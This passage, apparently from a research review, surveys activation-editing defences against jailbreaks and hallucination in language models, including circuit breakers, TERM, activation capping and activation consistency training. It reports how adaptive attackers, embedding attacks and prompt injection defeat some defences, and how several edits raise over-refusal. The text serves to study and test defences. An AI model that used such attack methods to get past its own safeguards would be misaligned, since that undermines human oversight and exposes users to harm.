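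LED was tested on Mistral-7B, which has weak safety training, and Llama 2 7B, which has strong safety training. The five types of attack used optimised text, rewrites by another model, evolving templates or fictional scenarios. LED reduced average attack success from 97% to 11% in Mistral and from 21% to under 1% in Llama. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.26 to 7.08 in Mistral and from 6.55 to 6.48 in Llama. Fine-tuning low-rank adapters on the same data left Mistral's attack success at 48%. More training data narrowed the gap between the two methods but didn't close it.

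Zhao and colleagues also compared edits to different layers of Mistral, here averaged over four attacks:

| Layers edited | Attack success rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24% | 6.78 |

Editing eight early layers blocked the most attacks but also lowered the MT-Bench score the most. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower score to the model becoming oversensitive to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This explanation is plausible, but the score can't confirm it because MT-Bench measures general answer quality. Spreading the edit across early and middle layers blocked nearly as many attacks and lowered the score about a third as much.

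The poor result for layer 26 fits the layer sweeps, in which late edits usually had little effect. Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless chose late layers in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, reasoning that these most strongly favour the agreeable openings that lead into harmful answers. They trained layers 29 and 30 of Mistral to make harmful answers less likely. In their main results for Mistral, attack success rose from 41% to 59% on optimised text and from 63% to 75% on rewrites, although the abstract reports a lower attack success rate. A judge model, however, rated the answers to both attacks as less harmful on average. In Llama 2, attack success fell slightly on these two attacks but rose from 62% to 70% on fictional scenarios.

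### Rerouting harmful activations

LED trains a model to give safe answers to harmful prompts. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead tried to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful text, whatever prompt led to them. In principle, this should work against attacks that nobody has anticipated. They used the low-rank adapters of LoRRA, with a different loss:

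L = c₁ · max(0, cos(R(x), R′(x))) + c₂ · ‖R(y) − R′(y)‖₂.

R denotes the original model's activations, and R′ denotes those of the model with adapters. The text x contains harmful content, while y is text on which behaviour should stay the same. The first term falls to zero once the new activations on x are at right angles to the old ones, and the second penalises any change on y. Nearly all the weight is on the first term early in training, but the two coefficients are equal by the end. Because the loss doesn't specify a target for the new activations on x, the model may respond to an attack with a refusal or with incoherent text.

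The tests covered plain harmful requests and nine attacks, ranging from manual prompts and translation to attacks that require access to the weights. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. MT-Bench scores barely changed, going from 7.60 to 7.53 in Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 in Llama 3. A version of Mistral trained directly against one type of attack had a higher attack success rate (31.7%) and a lower MT-Bench score (6.00). Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the text used to train the models to keep their existing behaviour, so it can't serve as an independent test of over-refusal in those models.

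Circuit breakers seemed to reduce performance more when Sheng and colleagues tested them on newer models. Attacks still succeeded 16% of the time against Llama 3.1, 13% against Qwen 2.5 and 30% against Gemma 2. Accuracy on school maths fell from 81% to 48% in Llama and from 96% to 17% in Qwen, though only from 79% to 73% in Gemma. The share of safe questions that the models didn't answer rose from 8% to 15% in Llama and from 3% to 27% in Qwen. These models might have needed different training settings, but developers can't assume that losses will be as small as in the original trial.

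SafeInt is trained to move the activations of jailbreak prompts into the region where the model represents plain harmful requests, which it already refuses. It edits the activation of the last prompt token at layer 12 using LoReFT, which replaces the activation's projections on a few learned directions. Training aims to make classifiers at later layers label the edited jailbreak as harmful, and to make its activations more similar to those of plain harmful requests than to those of harmless requests or to their own original values. It also aims to keep activations on harmless and plain harmful requests nearly unchanged.

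Wu and colleagues trained the edit on one type of attack and tested it on six, with 50 harmful requests for each. Average attack success fell from 67% to 3% in Vicuna-7B and from 13% to zero in Llama 2 7B. On a second set of requests, the rate in Vicuna fell from 57% to 3%. The MT-Bench score, which measures response quality, went from 5.21 to 5.09 in Vicuna and from 5.80 to 5.82 in Llama. Without the third training aim, Vicuna's score fell to 4.09 and some attacks succeeded more often. Editing worked best around layer 13, where different attacks were also most similar according to the classifiers.

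### Defences that don't use a refusal direction

TERM, from November 2026, specifies no target direction at all. It monitors how widely the model spreads its attention while writing. If a token attends to K earlier tokens with weights p₁ to p_K, the normalised entropy is

H = −(1/log K) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

This is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when the model spreads it evenly. TERM compares the average over recent tokens with the average at the end of the prompt. If attention stays more diffuse than it was there, a control signal C gradually rises from 0 towards 1. The method then rescales the update R that one layer adds to the residual stream:

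h′ = h + ωR, with ω = max(1 − βC, −1).

When ω is 1, the layer works normally. An ω of 0 removes the layer's update, and a negative ω reverses it. The constant β sets how strongly the signal acts.

Dang and colleagues tested seven types of attack and two over-refusal benchmarks on the same three models as AlphaSteer:

| Model | Attack success rate, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|
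| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62% → 3% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 59% → 2% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 70% → 11% | 13.7% → 6.8% |

The defence reduced over-refusal as well as attack success, which is unusual. General answer quality was about the same, with win rates of 49% to 52% against the unedited models, and the model in the speed test kept 94% of its original speed. However, the results depended heavily on the details of the method. When the rule could only shrink the layer's update and not reverse it, attack success in Llama stayed at 58%. Without the comparison to the prompt, the model refused 78% of the harmless requests. The formula does not refer to harm, so the method is not guaranteed to separate harmful from harmless requests, although it did so in these tests.

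The gains were also uneven on other models. Attack success fell from 55% to 13% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but only from 33% to 32% in the 8-billion version and from 20% to 15% in the 32-billion version. In the 14-billion version, over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

These figures don't show whether TERM is better than AlphaSteer. The unedited Qwen 2.5 model resisted one role-play attack 25% of the time in Sheng and colleagues' tests and 92% of the time in Dang and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues' gated method scored much lower in the later paper. Differences in prompts, settings or judges evidently change scores by as much as many of the reported gains.

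Researchers affiliated with Anthropic took another approach in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They looked at how a model's activations differ when it acts as its usual assistant and when it takes on other identities. The "assistant axis" is a direction that tracks this difference. Drift along it is relevant to jailbreaks because many of them ask the model to play a character who would answer. The edit, called activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection on the axis. If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ the minimum,

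h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0)v.

With τ = 2, an activation whose projection is 0.5 moves up to 2, while one at 3 doesn't change, so ordinary replies already above the minimum are unaffected. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 sampled replies, which is close to the average for the normal assistant. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that capping thresholds calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B, for which the best capping range was layers 46 to 53. If the model's normal state in another language lies below the minimum set in English, the cap will alter ordinary conversations. If it lies far above, the model can drift a long way before the cap acts. Translation is a common type of jailbreak, so an operator would need to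 calibrate and test the cap in each language users might write in.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Most of these results come from standard attacks that were not adapted to the defence, whereas a real attacker can study a defended model and adjust. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on TERM to future work, and the main tests of LED and AlphaSteer don't include an attacker trained to defeat the edit. Their low attack success rates are therefore evidence of protection against known attacks, but may overstate protection against an attacker who adapts.

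Zou and colleagues' original trial of circuit breakers included an attack that alters the token embeddings directly, which succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. A month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to this type of attack and reached 100% success against circuit breaker models. The original test was therefore too weak to support its reported figures. Because the attack requires access to the model's internals, Schwinn's result is directly relevant to open models, but it doesn't mean that someone typing ordinary text would always succeed. Zou and colleagues call this type of attack unrealistically strong.

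SafeInt did better in its own adaptive test, in which Wu and colleagues let two automated attacks optimise their prompts directly against the defended Vicuna model. One attack never succeeded, and the other succeeded on 6% of one set of requests and none of the other set. But the test reran standard attacks on the edited model, with 50 requests per set, and circuit breakers had also withstood their first tests.

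The most thorough adaptive trial of a defence based on activations is by Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, teaches a model to process a disguised request as it would the plain one. It minimises

L = Σ ‖h′(disguised request) − h(plain request)‖²,

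where h comes from the original model and h′ from the model being trained. The sum runs over every layer and over the few tokens that the two prompts share, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. A second term keeps activations on harmless prompts unchanged. ACT needs no examples of good answers, but it can only pass on the model's reaction to the plain request. If the model would answer that request, ACT gives it no reason to refuse the disguised version.

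Shah and colleagues trained each of five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on about 100 pairs of requests and 100 harmless prompts. For comparison, they also used the same pairs to train the models on outputs instead of activations, teaching each model to reproduce its own answers to the plain request. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended one. Each attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request, and a single success counted as a break. Each table cell gives the figures for no defence, output training and ACT, in that order.

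| Model | Attack success, fixed attacks (%) | Attack success, adaptive attacker (%) | General knowledge test, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 / 0 / 5 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83 / 81 / 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63 / 18 / 0 | 100 / 30 / 0 | 80 / 79 / 75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63 / 51 / 2 | 100 / 36 / 14 | 61 / 59 / 57 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74 / 14 / 11 | 88 / 57 / 33 | 70 / 69 / 67 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30 / 0 / 1 | 97 / 15 / 0 | 76 / 74 / 70 |

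Testing with fixed attacks could make a model look much safer than it was. Fixed attacks broke the undefended GPT-OSS-20B only 12% of the time, while the adaptive attacker succeeded on 94% of requests, though its 40 attempts explain some of the difference. On Phi-4, output training appeared to give perfect protection against fixed attacks, but it did not hold up as well against the adaptive attacker.

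Under adaptive attack, ACT resisted jailbreaks at least as well as output training on all five models, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output training. A version of output training that lowered accuracy as much might have resisted more attacks. MMLU also doesn't measure over-refusal. The nearest evidence comes from a steering vector that Shah and colleagues extracted from the trained Qwen3-8B model. When they added it to the original model, refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero at moderate strengths and reached about 21% at the highest. The trained model itself may behave differently.

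Shah and colleagues also replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that favoured answering. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the jailbreak requests, while most of those with output training tended to comply. ACT may hold up partly because it acts on tokens before the reasoning starts, so the tendency to refuse may already be in place by then.

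ACT was much less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or other text the model processes. An adaptive attacker with eight attempts per example still succeeded in 37% of cases on GPT-OSS-20B, about half on Phi-4, around 60% on the two Qwen models and nearly all on Gemma. In both trials the attacker could only write text, and Shah and colleagues warn that someone who can compute gradients through the defended model may still get past ACT. Schwinn used that kind of access against circuit breakers.

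## Trials on hallucination

The best-known early trials of edits to reduce hallucination used TruthfulQA, and several reported large gains. That test mainly covers popular misconceptions, so the gains are weak evidence that such edits stop a model from inventing a birth date for an obscure athlete. Later work examines what leads models to answer when they lack the information, and what else changes when the measured rate of hallucination falls.

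### Early gains on TruthfulQA

Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, edits individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. To choose the heads, they paired TruthfulQA's questions with their true and false answers and ran the resulting 5,918 pairs through LLaMA-7B. They then trained a linear classifier on each head's output at the last token. Many classifiers did no better than chance, but the best, for a head in layer 14, separated true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. This was about 40 percentage points above the accuracy of the model's own answers, which suggests that the model contained information about truth that its answers did not reflect.

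The edit changes the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. As the model writes each token, the edit adds

ασθ

to the head's output. Here θ is the difference of means between true and false answers, used only for its direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is 15. Each selected head therefore moves by 15 standard deviations, a very large shift, but the edit doesn't directly touch the model's other 976 heads.

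The edit doubled the main TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 30.5% to 43.5% when Li and colleagues fitted the edit on only 5% of the questions. Putting a few example questions and answers in the prompt instead gave 49.5%, and combining the examples with the edit gave 51.4%. In a separate comparison, shifting the heads in a random direction left the score almost unchanged at 31.2%, while shifting them along the difference of means raised it to 42.3%.

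Zou and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model's activations contain and what it answers. They scored the listed answers to each TruthfulQA question by how far the model's activations for each one lay along a truthfulness direction, then picked the highest. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, this method chose the right answer 55% to 59% of the time, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability was right only 31.0% of the time. In the 70-billion-parameter version, accuracy was higher with the activation method, at 66% to 70%, but not with the probability method, at 29.9%.

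These scores come from reading activations without editing them. Zou and colleagues' best edit, the contrast vectors described earlier, closed about three fifths of the gap between the 7-billion-parameter model's usual score and its best score from reading activations.

In adversarial representation engineering, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed direction with a target that changes during training. They took 500 general instructions and added "Please give a truthful answer" to half of them. A small classifier, the discriminator, learned to tell the activations for the two halves apart. Zhang and colleagues then froze the discriminator and trained low-rank adapters in selected layers to minimise

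−log p(discriminator labels the activation "truthful").

Next they retrained the discriminator on the edited model's activations, then repeated both steps. Retraining is meant to keep the model from learning activations that a fixed discriminator would label as truthful for irrelevant reasons, since a retrained discriminator can learn to reject them.

The edited Llama 2 model got 52.1% of the multiple-choice questions right, well above the 34.3% for the unedited model with the request for truth in its prompt, which the edit was trained to imitate. Zhang and colleagues also trained models in the opposite direction, which lowered accuracy to 11.8% in Llama 2 and 22.0% in Mistral. Random guessing would score 22.6%, so the Llama edit can't simply have made the model's answers random, though the Mistral edit might have.

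For Iter-AHMCL, Wu and colleagues first trained its two guide models, a positive one meant to hallucinate less and a negative one meant to hallucinate more. They then trained adapters on the main model, with layers 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 as targets, using the loss

L = L_LoRRA + α‖R′(x) − R⁺(x⁺)‖ − β‖R′(x) − R⁻(x⁻)‖.

Here R′(x) is the main model's activation on plain text, R⁺(x⁺) is the positive guide's activation on text that includes a request for truth, and R⁻(x⁻) is the negative guide's activation on text that includes a request for untruth. L_LoRRA is a loss adapted from Zou and colleagues' method. With α = 10 and β = 1, training pulls the main model strongly towards the positive guide and pushes it weakly away from the negative one. After each round, the best version of the main model becomes the new positive guide.

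Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 10.1 points on TruthfulQA across four models. They give detailed scores for three of the four, which gained 9.4 points on average. Most of that gain came from Llama 2, which improved by 19.4 points. Ordinary LoRRA alone accounted for 15.5 of those points.

Wu and colleagues chose the best version in each round by its TruthfulQA score, then reported results on the same benchmark, which probably inflated the gains. The first positive guide also scored slightly lower on TruthfulQA than the negative one (24.5% against 25.8%), so it is hard to attribute the main model's improvement to that guide being more truthful.

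The multiple-choice results from these trials are as follows:

| Edit | Model | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | Alpaca, 7 billion | 27.8% | 31.9% |
| Inference-time intervention | Vicuna, 7 billion | 33.3% | 38.9% |
| Contrast vectors | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 31.0% | 47.9% |
| Adversarial representation engineering | Llama 2, 7 billion | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Adversarial representation engineering | Mistral, 7 billion | 40.5% | 60.1% |
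| Iter-AHMCL | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 31.9% | 51.3% |
| Iter-AHMCL | Alpaca, 7 billion | 28.1% | 31.5% |
| Iter-AHMCL | Llama 3, 8 billion | 21.7% | 27.1% |

The edit that doubled Alpaca's score for written answers raised its multiple-choice accuracy by only four points. An edit can evidently change what a model writes far more than how it ranks a given list of answers.

### Misconceptions and obscure facts

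Training data often contains both a popular myth and its correction. A model may have learned both, so an edit can improve its answer by making the model favor the correction. An edit cannot do this for an obscure fact that the model never learned, so gains on TruthfulQA are weak evidence of gains on questions about such facts.

Li and colleagues also tested their edit, without refitting it, on two other sets of factual questions. For each question, the model chose between the true answer and a plausible false one written by GPT-4. The edit raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, which contains questions by trivia enthusiasts, and from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which contains real search queries. Guessing would give 50%, so the edited model was still close to chance on Natural Questions. The task is also easier than recalling an answer, because the model is shown the right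 one.

Iter-AHMCL tests, to a limited extent, whether models contradict a text they are given. Wu and colleagues had their edited models summarise news articles and used another model to rate each summary's factual consistency. Llama 2's average rating rose from 2.94 to 3.10, while the reference summaries averaged 4.69. Llama 3's rating fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.17. Even a gain of 19 points on TruthfulQA came with very little improvement in the factual consistency of summaries.

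Whether a model should rely on supplied text also depends on the question. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a November 2026 survey by Huang, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. That name is correct if the question is who held the office according to the passage, but if the question is who holds it today, the name is false even though it is faithful to the passage. An edit that makes a model rely more on supplied text would help with the first question and could make answers to the second worse.

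### Known and unknown names

When a model doesn't know a fact, the useful edit makes it decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in a model's internal representations that indicate whether it can recall facts about an entity. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

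They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break an activation into a few active parts at a time. Each part, or feature, has its own direction. For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues computed

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it.

A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. Subtracting the other way finds features for known names. The researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of name, to avoid features that work only for, say, films. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers, and in the smaller model the scores peaked around layer 9. A feature for unknown names was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and a feature for known names was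 active on LeBron James.

Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in a base model, which has no chat training, but the same directions worked in the chat version. They added a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the instruction. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model abstain almost every time. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced abstention, and in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown when it would otherwise have abstained. Removing the "unknown" direction from the weights greatly reduced abstention. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

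Part of the effect comes from attention. When the model recalls a fact about a person, attention heads in later layers normally attend to the last token of the name and copy information from it. The "unknown" direction reduced these heads' attention to that token, even for famous names, and the "known" direction increased it. Such an edit can therefore interfere with recall as well as make abstention more likely.

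The "unknown" direction also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, which it could presumably have answered. This limits its practical use, because adding the direction to every prompt would replace some false answers with abstentions but would also remove true ones. To be useful, the edit would need a way to detect when the model is about to invent something, and apply only then. The edit was also extremely strong, at about twice the length of the activation itself. The results therefore show that the directions can control abstention, but not that they do so at ordinary values. A later retest of these features provides evidence on whether unedited models rely on them.

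Ferrando and colleagues also found features that differed between right and wrong answers when the chat model did not abstain. The best such feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model responded to text about undisclosed or unknown information. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A gate based on it would still make many mistakes.

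### Answering without enough information

A model may answer a question even though it contains signals that the question is unanswerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. It used three kinds of unanswerable question: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need several facts, one of which is in a missing document. Each set also included answerable questions.

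They took the scores a model gives to possible next tokens at the end of the prompt, before it has written anything, and computed the margin

Δ = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention.

A positive margin means that the model favours answering, which Nguyen and colleagues call committing. The sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

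Each attention head and feedforward network adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin can be split into their contributions:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K, with v_k = d·c_k.

Here c_k is the output of component k, d is the difference between the scoring matrix's vectors for the two tokens, and κ is the sum of the constants and the embedding's contribution. The split treats the final rescaling of the activation as fixed. A positive v_k pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstention. If κ is zero, the earlier components contribute 6 in total and the later ones contribute −4, then the margin is 2 and the model answers, even though the later components push towards abstention.

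The models followed a similar pattern. Over the first 80% of the layers, contributions built up in favour of answering, whether the model eventually answered the unanswerable question or abstained. When it abstained, the contributions then turned sharply negative. When it answered, they kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too late to prevent an answer. On average, the margin favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model.

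To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each component's output by an adjustable gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure either to close all the gates or to open them all. They classified components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close as promoting answers, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open as promoting abstention. The two groups made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

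Removing the components labelled as promoting answers made the models answer more, with abstentions turning into answers far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). The models also became worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so these components seem to help with that distinction as well as push towards answering. The evidence is therefore stronger for signals to abstain arriving late than for a simple contest between two groups of components.

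Nguyen and colleagues also tested an edit that multiplied the outputs of the components labelled as promoting abstention by factors of up to 3. The share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions on which they abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the total number of errors would have stayed almost the same. The models still answered some unanswerable questions even when the factor was 1,000.

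Nguyen and colleagues got a better result by reading activations without editing them. They trained a small network, which they call a policy, to predict from the selected components' contributions whether a question was answerable. The share of correct choices between answering and abstaining rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. A network that read the same number of randomly chosen components got 69.4%, which supports the choice of components.

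The gain came mainly from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If there were about as many answerable as unanswerable questions, as the unedited scores imply, the policy still let the model answer about a quarter of the unanswerable ones. The comparison also favoured the policy, because Nguyen and colleagues used labelled questions to train it and set its cut-off but left the margin's cut-off at zero. On two datasets not used in training, the average gain was 6.9 points. None of these tests covers false answers to answerable questions.

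### Hallucination as a trait

The edits above are meant to make a model answer particular questions truthfully or abstain. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) instead treats a general propensity to hallucinate as a character trait, alongside sycophancy and "evil". From only a plain-language description of a trait, an automated procedure produces contrasting examples. The vector is the mean activation with the trait minus the mean activation without it, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Subtracting a multiple of the vector at run time suppresses the trait, even if the model picked it up unintentionally during fine-tuning.

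Researchers can also intervene along the vector during fine-tuning to stop the trait from developing. The abstract of *Persona vectors* reports that, without any edit, researchers can use the vectors to monitor changes in a model's behaviour during use and to predict the changes that training will cause. The vectors can also help identify the training data responsible for these changes.

This approach may suit developers whose fine-tuning data teaches a model to make things up. However, a model that hallucinates less might give more correct answers, abstain more often, or make fewer claims, and a single hallucination score doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

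### What changes when the hallucination rate falls?

Huang's survey covers 116 works, 48 of them on changes to internal states, and sets out a way to separate better answers from fewer answers. Let C be the share of questions that the model answers, and R the error rate among those answers. Then

errors per question asked = C × R.

Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. After an edit, it answers only 70 and gets 21 of those wrong. It makes 30% fewer errors, but its answers are no more reliable, because 30% of them are still wrong. A trial that reports only errors per question would make this edit look like a success. The reduction could still be useful where false answers are harmful, but the trial should also report the abstentions.

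Li and colleagues' results can be separated in a similar way. Since their main score is the rate of true answers multiplied by the rate of informative ones, dividing it by the first gives the second:

| Model | True answers, before → after | Informative answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% |

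Alpaca gave almost as many informative answers after the edit, so widespread abstention can't explain its gain. In the other two models, uninformative answers may account for part of the gain. Increasing the strength of the edit also made LLaMA-7B reply "I have no comment" to more questions, and its main score first rose and then fell.

The main score can also rise while truthfulness falls. Huang cites DoLa, which compares the predictions of an early layer and the last layer instead of editing activations. In a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The share of informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, but the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The combined score rose because the model answered more often, though a reader who saw only that score might think the model had become more truthful.

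An edit can increase the total number of correct answers while making some previously correct answers wrong. Huang proposes running the same questions with and without the edit and reporting both the share of wrong answers that it corrects and the share of correct answers that it spoils. An edit that corrects 15 answers and spoils 5 has the same net gain as one that corrects 10 and spoils none, but the second is safer for users who already depend on the model's correct answers.

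In longer text, a model can reduce its hallucinations by stopping sooner. The clearest evidence comes from models that describe images, which are often scored by the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the picture. Suppose each object a model mentions has a 10% chance of being invented, independently of the others. A caption with ten objects then has a 65% chance of containing an invented one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a caption with five has a 41% chance. Halving the length makes the model look more accurate, although each object it mentions is just as likely to be invented.

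Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, found this kind of shortening with a steering method called VTI. VTI finds its direction by comparing activations on an original image with those on a perturbed version. As the researchers increased its strength, hallucinations fell and captions became shorter. To find the cause, they fed the edited and unedited models the same text and measured, at each step,

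margin = highest score of any other token − score of the token that ends the text.

The edit lowered this margin throughout, so the model was more likely to stop at any point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that VTI reduces hallucination by ending captions early rather than by selectively correcting them. Their evidence supports early stopping as a cause, but determining whether VTI also makes individual claims more accurate would require comparing captions of equal length.

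Checking caption length isn't sufficient either, because a second method, Nullu, kept captions as long as before or made them slightly longer but shifted the model's vocabulary towards rarer words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute these side effects to the way such steering directions are found. Disturbing an image at random alters many things besides the tendency to hallucinate, and the resulting direction includes them all. Their alternative, MESA, trains a small change to the model's representation of the image that makes hallucination-related outputs more likely while keeping the probabilities of most other tokens close to the original. It then derives the steering direction from the shifts this change causes in the activations. They report that MESA reduces hallucinations while changing length and vocabulary less than earlier methods did.

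Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored abstention directly in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*. They asked three vision-language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters whether short descriptions matched images, and recorded separate probabilities for a right answer, a wrong answer and "Uncertain". To compute their steering directions, they divided false descriptions into obvious and elusive ones, based on how many of five people found the error within 15 seconds.

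Removing a direction for either type of error reduced wrong answers and increased right ones in all three models, so the edits did more than make the models say "Uncertain". Each direction worked better on its own type of error. In the smallest model, removing the direction for obvious errors cut the hallucination rate by 32% on obvious errors and 25% on elusive ones. An edit tuned on errors that people notice easily may be less effective against the errors most likely to mislead them. The models only judged descriptions they were given, so the trial couldn't show whether the edits would also shorten text the models wrote themselves.

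## Whether the edited direction is one the model itself uses

A model can respond strongly to a vector whose direction plays little part in its ordinary processing. An increase in refusal or abstention after adding a vector therefore does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour through that direction. If the model does, a developer could also monitor the direction for early signs of trouble, or remove the behaviour by removing the direction.

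### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting control and use to go together is the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Chris Olah divided it into two claims in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). "Composition as addition" means that a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a vector's length measures how strongly the concept is present, or how confident the model is that it's there. With concept directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and intensities x₁, x₂ and so on,

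activation = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

If formality were the direction (1, 0) and cheerfulness (0, 1), a very formal and slightly cheerful sentence might have the activation (5, 1), where the numbers give the intensity of each property. Intensity has an obvious meaning for properties that come in degrees, such as loudness. For other properties, such as whether a text is about a particular person, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests interpreting intensity as how strongly the input brings the property to mind.

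A concept can span more than one dimension without violating either claim. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) examined concepts represented as circles, such as the days of the week. Olah argued that a circle can still be linear in the relevant sense, as long as each point on it keeps its meaning when its vector is scaled.

Researchers also disagree about how far the hypothesis extends. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts are represented roughly linearly, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. A single edit needs only the weak version, provided the concept it targets is one of the linear ones. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes a further assumption, that logically independent concepts have perpendicular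 directions under a suitable definition of angle. If this held exactly, steering one concept would not affect the others.

A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis. With word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" can give "queen", and linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations. Interventions on activations also support it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work in which shifting activations along a truth direction made models treat false statements as true, and work in which a harmfulness direction made them treat harmless instructions as harmful.

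*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) looked at intensity more closely by varying the steering strength α. The behaviour changed roughly in proportion to α between −1 and 1, then levelled off. This is the pattern one would expect if α shifts the log-odds of the behaviour by a constant amount per unit:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bα.

With a = 0 and b = 1, the probability of the behaviour is 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% at vector strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each added unit of strength raises the probability by less than the one before.

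### Hewitt's counterexamples

Hewitt's two constructions from November 2026 contradict both parts of the hypothesis, that a vector's length measures intensity and that adding vectors combines their concepts. His first vector produced a different task at each of four lengths, rather than more of the same task as it got longer. The sum of his two single-task vectors produced an unrelated third task instead of a mixture of the two.

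These vectors may be unnatural. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, which adjusts thousands of numbers in each vector and could easily find odd directions that the model never uses. A difference of means or a sparse autoencoder feature at least comes from activations on ordinary text, so it might behave more regularly.

Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. He argues that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also a strange object, and that it isn't clear what should count as a basic feature. He also notes that gradient-trained vectors steer better. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts, but thinks safety work shouldn't depend on it.

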